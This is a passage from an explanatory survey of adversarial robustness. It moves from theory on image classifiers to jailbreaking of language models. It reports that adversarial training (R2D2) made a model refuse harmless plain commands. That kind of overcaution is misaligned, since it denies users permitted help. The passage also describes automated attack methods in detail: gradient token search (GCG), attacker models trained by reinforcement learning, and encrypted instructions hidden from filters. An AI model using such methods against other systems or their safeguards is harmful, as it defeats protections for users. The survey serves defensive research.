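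The extra examples do not need labels, as Carmon and colleagues' experiments suggested. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason. The error under attack splits, much as in TRADES, into an accuracy part and a stability part, and only the accuracy part depends on labels. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes robust overfitting largely to the limited size of the training sample.

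The theorem applies to every learning method, including one that first trains an image generator on the same data. If a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 raises robust accuracy, the original 50,000 images must have contained more usable information than earlier training extracted, given what developers had already built into their networks. Developers can use more compute to extract that information, but the data still limit how much they can extract.

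### Lower clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which even unlimited data does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with the label. With 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can reverse those means, and a classifier that relies on the weak features is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

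No classifier can have the best of both. If its clean error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

p·δ / (1 − p),

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. At p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. To beat 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak features against the strong one. The attacker can then make an ordinary input look exactly like one of those exceptions.

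Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training objective matters in this problem. A standard linear classifier trained on unlimited ordinary data exceeds 99% clean accuracy but stays below 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. Scaling up ordinary training therefore cannot replace training on attacks here.

The conflict exists because Tsipras and colleagues chose a problem in which no classifier can have both near-perfect clean accuracy and near-perfect robust accuracy. Real images may not be like that. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy rose together from 2017 to 2023, so the earlier models were not at such a limit. But more data does not necessarily close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that extra examples can widen this gap for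 two simple kinds of data.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real images contain weak features of this kind. On their account, adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

In their main experiment, they picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A slightly altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so nearly the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the small alterations usefully connected the images to their labels, so these alterations must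 have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered images of the target class.

Two replies from 2019 limit the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks and taught a new network nothing useful, so fragile features explain some adversarial examples, particularly those that transfer, but not all. Eric Wallace trained a network only on unaltered images that another network had misclassified, using its wrong answers as labels, and the new network still learned to classify real images. He suggested that in both this experiment and the original, the first network's wrong answers pass on what it had learned. Where fragile features do explain adversarial examples, ordinary training with more data should teach a network to use those features better, not to ignore them.

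### More parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. For n training examples with d dimensions each and a model with p parameters, they proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

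Lipschitz constant ≥ c·√(n·d / p)

for any model that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level. Here c depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits. Merely fitting the data takes about n parameters, but fitting it smoothly takes about n·d.

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function chosen before seeing the data has almost the same output for nearly all inputs, so the chance that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension and L is the function's Lipschitz constant. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

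Isoperimetry is the assumption that smooth functions are nearly constant across the data. It holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary data as order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images (n) and 3,072 dimensions (d), this is barely above 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

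Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real data but called the comparison highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so they used an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST. The law then requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, while Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust at between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggested 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, ten to a thousand times more than robust networks had in 2021.

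Even if these estimates are right, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. For the original CIFAR-10 training set, n·d is 154 million parameters if d counts every pixel value. The record model has 366 million and still misclassifies a quarter of attacked images. The law also concerns fit to the training data, not robustness on new images, and it does not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise.

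### A robust classifier that nobody can find

Finding a robust classifier can take too much computation even when a good one exists and there is enough data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed such a case in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*. A simple linear classifier can learn the task when there are no attacks, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. But any method that learns only from averages over the data, as most training algorithms in effect do, needs exponentially many averages to find it.

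The proof uses a task built for the purpose, and there is no evidence that photographs resemble it. The steady gains from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 suggest that training can find much of the robust solution for that dataset. Still, the proof shows that enough data and a large enough network don't always make robustness practical.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the best-known method for large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has p₂, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

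R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 0.58. Because the defender estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

More noise gives a larger certified radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, with noise of 0.25, clean accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. Noise of 1.0 reduced clean accuracy to 44%. A radius of 0.5 is also small by the per-pixel measure, because a change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness step.

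The guarantee depends on a limit on how much an input can change while the correct answer stays the same, and freely worded text has no such limit. Adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it replaces every word. A defender can certify a model against limited edits, such as a few changed characters, but a limit wide enough to include every paraphrase of a harmful request would also include harmless requests.

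### Limits of alignment by training

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) studied language models with no limit on the wording of prompts in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treated a model's output distribution as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one with a small weight α. A prompt shifts weight towards the bad component if that component is more likely than the other to produce it, as evidence shifts a probability in Bayes' rule. They proved that if the two components differ enough, a sufficiently long prompt can bring out the bad behaviour with probability close to 1.

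Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely under the bad component. Six sentences make the two components about equally likely, and eight give the bad one a weight of 99%. If further training reduces α to one in a trillion, the attacker needs only six more sentences. Safety training that makes bad behaviour rarer therefore lengthens the attack only in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which α falls.

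The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, and a limit on prompt length can block the attack. It also proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker could find it with little compute.

### Filters that cannot recognise a harmful prompt

Developers can also put a separate filter in front of the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no efficient prompt filter works. In their construction, the attacker encrypts an instruction and uses the encrypted bits in place of random ones when generating an innocent-looking text. The model that receives this text recovers the bits, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

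The decryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set number of steps to solve. The solver squares a number r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of n can take a shortcut. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings lead to 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after division by 20, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. If the standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the attacker can set the puzzle with little computation, the model has time to solve it, and a much faster filter cannot distinguish the text from a harmless one.

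A filter with as much computation as the model could solve the puzzle, so Ball and colleagues add versions in which the model holds a secret key. These defeat every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient. They also prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computation than the model. That result applies only where it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful, because otherwise an output filter is easy to build.

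Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but say that a vulnerability in Ethereum smart contracts also looked contrived before attackers used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The example is a fair reason not to dismiss the construction, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces models that decode hidden puzzles and obey them. The theorems do not rule out filters that work well on existing models, or safeguards that can inspect a model's internals.

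### Where scale is enough

| Result | What robustness requires | Does more scale provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | About √d times as many examples | More data does; compute alone does not |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Giving up fragile features | No, if clean accuracy must also stay near 100% |
| Bubeck and Sellke | About n·d parameters | Size is necessary but may not be enough |
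| Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | Exponentially many averages | No feasible amount does |
| Wolf and colleagues | Complete removal of the behaviour, or short prompts | Not while any trace remains and prompts can be long |
| Ball and colleagues | A filter as strong as the model, or access to its internals | A larger filter solves the puzzles but not the versions with keys |

For images, the results on data and parameters support further scaling, and neither of the two negative results applies to photographs without extra assumptions. The outlook is worse for language models, mainly because the threat models in these proofs put few limits on what the attacker may write.

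## Attack experiments on language models: from token search to trained attacker models

Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt can bring out any behaviour a model retains, but they didn't establish how hard that prompt is to find. Researchers have measured this difficulty with several kinds of automatic search. Some use gradients to choose which tokens to swap, some have another language model write and revise the attacks, some alter and combine old prompts to make new ones, and some train the attacker model by trial and error. All of them try an input, score the result and use the score to choose what to try next.

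### Searching token by token

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss for those numbers, but can only use embeddings that belong to real tokens. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced for text classifiers in 2018, estimates the effect of replacing one character or token with another as

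change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L,

where e is the old embedding, e′ is the new one and ∇L is the gradient at e. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the attacker can therefore rank all 640,000 possible swaps at once.

This is the same straight-line approximation that FGSM uses on images, but it works less well here because changing a token is a large step. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used gradient-guided swaps to find short strings that trigger unwanted output when added to many different texts. The greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request. It uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

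Checking the trial swaps takes a lot of compute. With 500 rounds and 500 swaps per round (illustrative numbers), one attack takes 250,000 forward passes, while a ten-step PGD attack on an image takes ten forward and ten backward passes. The attacker also needs the model's weights to compute gradients, although some of the suffixes transfer to other models.

Most strings found this way are gibberish. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted attacks in ordinary language, because these are closer to what users type and make it easier to see why a model fails.

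### One model attacks another

Perez and colleagues attacked a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. A third model, with 1.4 billion parameters, judged whether each reply was offensive. The method needs only the chatbot's replies, not its gradients.

They generated questions in four ways. In the simplest, zero-shot generation, they gave the attacker the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. The attacker produced 500,000 different questions, and the judge flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

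For few-shot generation, they put five of those questions into the list as examples. They picked each with a probability proportional to exp(p/T), where p is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, and a lower T favours successful questions more strongly. At T = 0.1, a question with p = 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with p = 0.

They also trained the attacker for one round on its own successful questions, which is supervised learning. Finally, they continued from that model with reinforcement learning, in which the attacker writes a question, receives a reward and becomes more likely to write questions that earned high rewards. The reward was

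−log(1 − p),

which is 0.7 when the judge is undecided and 4.6 when it is 99% sure that the reply is offensive. Text without a question mark earned −3. To stop the attacker from repeating one successful question, the training also penalised it for moving away from its starting behaviour. The weight of this penalty is α in the table.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Three-word sequences that are unique |
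|---|---|---|
| 280B attacker, zero-shot | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| 280B attacker, few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| 280B attacker, supervised | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| 280B attacker, reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| The same, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| The same, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| 7B attacker, few-shot, T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 79.1% |
| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 69.1% |

Raising the attacker's success rate tends to make its questions less varied. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which often produced offensive replies. The 42.3% success rate therefore mostly measures how well one trick works. An attacker that succeeded a tenth as often but asked more varied questions could reveal more separate faults.

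The 7B row is a useful check on the value of compute. An attacker with a fortieth of the parameters and no extra training did about as well as the large one trained with reinforcement learning at α = 0.4, and its questions were more varied. Training the large attacker took 128 TPU v3 machines. But the small attacker's questions were cruder. The judge rated 36% of them as offensive in themselves, compared with 13.5% of the large attacker's.

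People wrote the questions in the human row for an earlier project, to provoke other chatbots. They are a static attack on Gopher, so the comparison favours the trained attackers, which had adapted to it.

Perez and colleagues also changed the attacker's prompt to find failures unrelated to offensive language. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some directed users to real helplines in the wrong context. Of the replies to the original 500,000 questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. The chatbot also became more offensive as conversations went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely. Some of these findings suggested a direct fix. For example, developers could delete a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in the training text.

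### Human attackers at a similar scale

In the same year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks written by people for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. The first was a plain language model, and the second had a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, which generates several responses and returns the one that scores best. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses of the kind people prefer.

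The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. As with Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers, increasing size did little to improve robustness without a suitable training objective, although RLHF is broader than training on explicit attacks.

People and attacker models also seem to find different things. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply, and 37 of them never occurred in the earlier human data. People relied more on open provocation, and 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with 19% or less for the 280B attackers. Comparing Ganguli and colleagues' 38,961 attacks with the 500,000 machine-written questions can't show which approach is more productive, because neither total counts distinct weaknesses.

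### Attackers that revise, and prompts that breed

Perez and colleagues' zero-shot attacker never received the chatbot's replies. In PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, the attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt. It then receives the defender's reply and a judge's score from 1 to 10, notes what to improve and revises the prompt. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, arranges the revisions as a tree, so that the attacker can develop several versions and drop weak ones. Each attempt takes a call to the attacker, one to the defender and usually one to the judge. The attacker's parameters never change, so it can improve only by using the text of earlier attempts.

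Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts, alters or combines the most successful ones, and adds any good results to the pool. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, studied a hybrid based on an attack from 2024. A small network trained by reinforcement learning chooses whether a helper model writes a prompt similar to an old one, crosses the old one with another, or lengthens, shortens or rephrases it.

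Against four small open models, unmodified harmful questions succeeded 14–39% of the time, and the better version of the attack succeeded 35–63%. A reply counted as a success if it closely resembled one from a model without safety training and contained no words of refusal. Some of the replies from that model may themselves have been refusals, which would inflate the rates.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues then changed one component at a time. Doubling the number of alterations from five to ten made the attack worse with the same training budget, apparently because the network had more choices to explore. They also compared a graded reward with a binary one (1 for success, 0 for failure). The graded reward did better on the two Llama models (36.8% against 32.4% on the smaller one), but the binary reward did better on the other two (63.1% against 46.4% on Qwen3-4B). When filters screened both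 the prompts and the replies, the graded reward did better in every case.

They call graded rewards a main driver of success, but the tests without filters don't support a claim that strong. The full set of results better supports the narrower claim that graded feedback helps when full successes are too rare to learn from.

### Training the attacker

Recent work usually trains attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes several prompts for the same goal, and each one receives a reward r. The training then calculates

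A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes prompts with a positive A more likely. If every prompt in the group fails completely, the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method at Microsoft to train attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Another copy of GPT-4.1 graded the defender's replies for relevance, harm and detail. They added a separate reward for the attacker's prompt because the grade for the reply gave the attacker no direct feedback on it. They set that reward to zero when numbered lists, code blocks or similar formatting in the prompt suggested that the attacker was answering the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to do it.

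The results below are for an attacker with 14 billion parameters. Each is the share of 200 forbidden HarmBench requests for which it obtained a harmful reply, according to HarmBench's own classifier.

| | One message | Up to five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Trained attacker | 79.5% | 91.0% |

Training adds 46.5 points with one message and 31.0 with five. The extra messages add 27.0 points without training and 11.5 with it. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, training accounts for about two-thirds of the 58-point rise. The two gains overlap, partly because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. Training also involves compute as well as method, since the attacker had to practise on GPT-4.1 many times beforehand, and that compute is not included in the table.

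Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried removing the same 14-billion-parameter model's tendency to refuse, as an alternative to training it to attack. This version reached only 25.5% with one message and 55.0% with five, slightly below the ordinary untrained version. A model evidently has to learn to attack well, at least at this size.

Attacker size mattered less than training. SEMA, a rival method, writes all its messages before seeing any replies. It succeeded on 80.5% of HarmBench requests with a 3-billion-parameter attacker and 84.5% with a 14-billion-parameter one, a difference of eight requests. The five-message attacker in the table did better, with 91.0%, perhaps because it could react to each reply. But SEMA was slightly ahead on AdvBench, which supplied both attackers' training goals, with 92.5% against 90.0%.

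These attackers learn to extract one broad kind of harmful content. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker at NVIDIA that takes any goal described in plain language, such as getting a model to write malware. For each training goal, a large model wrote examples, ways of disguising the request and a marking scheme for the judge. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, received a low reward for unusable output, a slightly higher reward for a well-formed attack that failed and a high reward for success.

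They then tested the trained attacker on goals not used in training and scored it with detectors from an open-source security tool instead of the marking schemes. It still did better than the untrained Qwen3-8B. Because the detectors weren't used in training, the attacker could not have raised this score merely by learning the quirks of its judge.

### Why attackers settle on one trick

The "invisible" questions were an early case of a general problem. An ordinary reward is as high for the thousandth use of a trick as for the first, so the best policy is to repeat the best trick. Perez and colleagues' penalty slowed the drift toward repetition, but the attacks succeeded less often.

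In 2024, Beutel and colleagues changed how the attacker is rewarded. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker receives a specific goal for each attempt, and part of its reward depends on how far an attack's embedding lies from those of other attacks, so a new trick gets a higher reward than a repeated one. Padmakumar and colleagues instead vary the attacker's instructions by combining many examples of a goal with many disguises.

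Bullwinkel and colleagues' own attackers narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. The researchers tried two recent remedies that keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random. One raised variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the token choices random but didn't change the dominant strategy, since an attacker can word the same trick in thousands of ways. The researchers suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, which is close to Beutel and colleagues' approach.

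How much this matters depends on the purpose of the attack. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs many. A model trained against a narrow range of attacks may resist few others.

### Method and effort at 120 attempts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest comparison of attack methods given the same number of attempts in *Red-TTT*. Every method used attackers based on the same 7-billion-parameter model and had 120 attempts at each of the 200 HarmBench requests. The baseline, best-of-N, draws 120 independent prompts and keeps the best. Red-TTT instead divides the attempts into 15 rounds of eight and updates the attacker's parameters after each round, using the rewards from that round and up to two of the best earlier prompts. It resets the attacker before the next request.

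One successful prompt is enough, so Red-TTT doesn't try to raise the average reward. It replaces the GRPO formula with

A = softmax(βr) − 1/n,

where n is the number of prompts and softmax turns the rewards into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose four prompts earn rewards of 0, 2, 2 and 3. GRPO would encourage the last three, because all of them are above the average of 1.75. With β = 5, the new formula gives the best prompt almost all the weight and discourages the other three. Red-TTT starts with a small β and reaches 5 in the final round.

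A single attempt succeeded on 8.5% of requests, averaged over four defenders and three kinds of attacker. With 120 attempts, Best-of-N reached 55.9% and Red-TTT, which also updates the attacker, reached 72.4%. About three-quarters of the rise came from the extra attempts and a quarter from updating the attacker. PAIR and TAP reached only about 14% and 15% with the same number of attempts. Hu and colleagues infer that feedback helps more when it is used to update the attacker's parameters than when it is added to the prompt as text. However, a small attacker may be bad at learning from its own failures, and PAIR might do better with a stronger one.

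The starting attacker also made a large difference. These are averages over the four defenders.

| Starting attacker | Best-of-N | Red-TTT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to attack | 38.1% | 57.3% | 19.1 |
| Trained in advance by reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 79.0% | 17.6 |
| Rewriting steps designed by people | 68.3% | 80.9% | 12.6 |

Fixed, human-designed rewriting steps from 2024, which disguise a request and place it inside another task, added 30 points to plain sampling. That is more than either training in advance or updating during the attack added.

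The budget of 120 counts the prompts that the attacker generates, but not the 15 gradient updates per request or the scoring. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, and training on one takes 4 to 6. Red-TTT trains on 147 prompts per request, counting repeats, so the attacker uses roughly three to five times as much compute as in best-of-N. Red-TTT also bases part of the reward on the defender's grade of its own reply, which doubles the calls to the defender. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that developers meter and limit queries, while updates run on the attacker's own machine. But the grading calls are also queries, and the budget omits them.

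The missing compute probably does not explain the whole gain. Hu and colleagues kept sampling in only one case, with the plain attacker against Llama-3-8B, and there best-of-N needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT, well over a factor of five.

The method is fragile, though. In the same case, Red-TTT scored 66.0% and best-of-N 49.0%, but most changes to a single component of Red-TTT lowered its score to between 46% and 50%. Using the standard GRPO formula gave 50.0%. Some of the gain may also come from the attacker learning not to refuse. In both examples that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, the attacker at first refused to write an attack. But this can't be the main cause, since the attacker trained in advance gained almost as much.

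### What the judge adds

Red-TTT's reward depends mainly on the HarmBench classifier, which also helps decide whether the attack succeeded. Hu and colleagues therefore had a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, re-score the replies that the plain attacker obtained. It first used HarmBench's instructions, then a stricter set that also required the reply to be useful.

| Defender | Red-TTT, HarmBench classifier | Red-TTT, Gemini | Lead over best-of-N, HarmBench classifier | Lead, Gemini | Lead, Gemini with stricter rules |
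|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 45.5% | 17.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.5% | 20.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 71.5% | 49.5% | 22.5 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.0% | 35.5% | 17.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

Red-TTT stays ahead against every defender, but its average lead falls from 19 points to 9, and to 7.5 with the stricter rules. Hu and colleagues write that the effect does not shrink along with the success rates, but in their own figures it does. The 17-fold reduction in attempts also depends on the original classifier and would probably be smaller with another judge.

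The result for gpt-oss-20b is the most striking because Gemini, following the same instructions, rejected most of the supposed successes. Repeated attempts make such disagreements more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 120 attempts is about 70%. An attack that keeps the highest-scoring reply selects for the judge's mistakes as well as real failures, and an attacker trained on the scores can learn to cause those mistakes.

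Judges had been unreliable from the start. Perez and colleagues' judge misclassified 15.5% of the statements in its test data, far more than the 3.7% of replies that it flagged in the zero-shot experiment. Gopher's replies may have been easier to classify, but the 18,444 flagged replies probably include many false alarms, and the judge will have missed some real failures.

It had also learned to treat any opening remark as suspicious, because a provocative person always spoke first in its training conversations. As a result, it flagged 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as of the chatbot's replies. When Perez and colleagues put "Hello" before each question, so that the question no longer came first, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

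Mohammedalamen and colleagues used a similarity measure instead of language-model judges, citing evidence that such judges can do no better than chance when attacks and models change. The similarity measure also has faults, because a reply can resemble a harmful one without being useful to an attacker.

### What carried over from images

The main lesson from images, to optimise the attack against the particular model, also holds for language models. Hu and colleagues tried the prompts that Red-TTT had found against Llama-3-8B, unchanged, on other defenders. Judged by the HarmBench classifier alone, the success rate fell from 77.5% to 29.0% on gpt-4.1-mini and 7.5% on gpt-oss-20b. An attacker model transfers much better than its prompts because it can write new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their five-message attacker only against GPT-4.1, yet it succeeded on 82–89% of HarmBench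 requests against three other defenders.

The reliable, easily computed gradients used to attack image classifiers did not carry over to language models. Attacker models receive only a few scores for each complete reply, from a judge that may be wrong. Researchers have compensated by making many attempts and by using attacker models whose strong language ability comes from general pretraining rather than research on robustness.

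## Controlled experiments on language models: training against attacks

An attack that succeeds is useful to a developer only if training on it helps the model resist other attacks. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), an early test of this on generated text, used people as the attackers. A system at Redwood Research had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence in which no character was injured. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a small classifier with 304 million parameters rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. An attack succeeded if it contained an injury and the classifier still rated it safe.

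Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote 1,492 by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased these into 12,514 more, and contractors then produced another 4,904 with a rewriting tool. The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score, so this was in effect a token search in which a person chose each edit.

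| Average time to find one attack | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on all three kinds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Every classifier trained on the same number of examples, with attacks replacing some of the ordinary stories, so the improvement didn't come from extra data. On ordinary stories, the classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. They missed so few mostly because the threshold was strict, which also made them reject about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

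Doubling the attacker's time is a modest gain, since the new time is still under an hour. The researchers could also find more blatant failures than their contractors did. They tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. Later researchers succeeded, and also began to train the language model being attacked instead of a separate filter.

### Text attacks inside the training loop

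In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) adapted Mądry and colleagues' training loop to text, using the token search GCG as the attack. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, far too long to start afresh at every update. Their method, R2D2, therefore reuses previous attacks as starting points, as "free" training does on images. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each update it picks eight, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

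The model learns by minimising

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + L(harmless conversations),

where x is the attacked prompt, t is the harmful reply that GCG is trying to produce, r is a fixed refusal and p is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The first term makes the harmful reply less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third is the ordinary training loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

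GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the trained R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later reported success rates on the same model of 7.8% for GCG but 59.9% for PAIR, whose attacks are written in ordinary language.

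R2D2 also made the model refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the model refused a plain command to tell a story but told one when asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer some harmful requests. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. Commonly used tests of knowledge did not reveal the problem because they leave out the chat format in which the model refuses.

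### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search over tokens by attacking the embeddings directly. An attacker who may change them freely, without matching any real token, can use gradients much as PGD does on images. The attack takes ten steps and stays within a budget of 5–10% of the average size of an embedding. It looks for the change δ that makes a chosen harmful reply h most likely. Training then minimises

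−log p(s | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ),

where s is a safe reply. One version, CAT, adds a loss on harmless conversations as R2D2 does. Another, CAPO, compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model and discourages it from moving too far away, so it needs no harmless conversations.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
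| Updates to the model | 500 | 780 | 360 |
| Hours of computing on one A100 chip | 128 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The hours for R2D2 come from Mazeika and colleagues, who report 16 hours on eight chips. The other hours are based on the 3.2 seconds per update that Xhonneux and colleagues measured. The embedding methods take about 180 and 400 times fewer hours than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues claim a 299-fold reduction in passes, but they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, four times as many as Mazeika and colleagues report. Some of the reduction in hours also comes from training only a small set of added parameters.

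Users can't type an altered embedding, so the method is useful only if resistance to such changes carries over to text. In tests on 40 HarmBench requests, it largely did. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a CAT model and 40% against the R2D2 model from the same family. Phi-3-mini, a small model, resisted all three main attacks on all 40 requests after CAPO training, although a test of this size can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 7%. CAT was less reliable, and PAIR still often succeeded against two of the CAT-trained models.

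As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues trained another model with CAPO but without attacks, and saw no gain in robustness. They also found that training with one attack step gave about as much robustness as training with ten, though it reduced usefulness slightly more. Their other evidence for the link between embedding attacks and text attacks is weaker. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value implies that they compared only four models.

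The CAT model refused far fewer harmless commands than the R2D2 model. Even so, a larger perturbation budget made models more robust but less useful, as it does with image classifiers.

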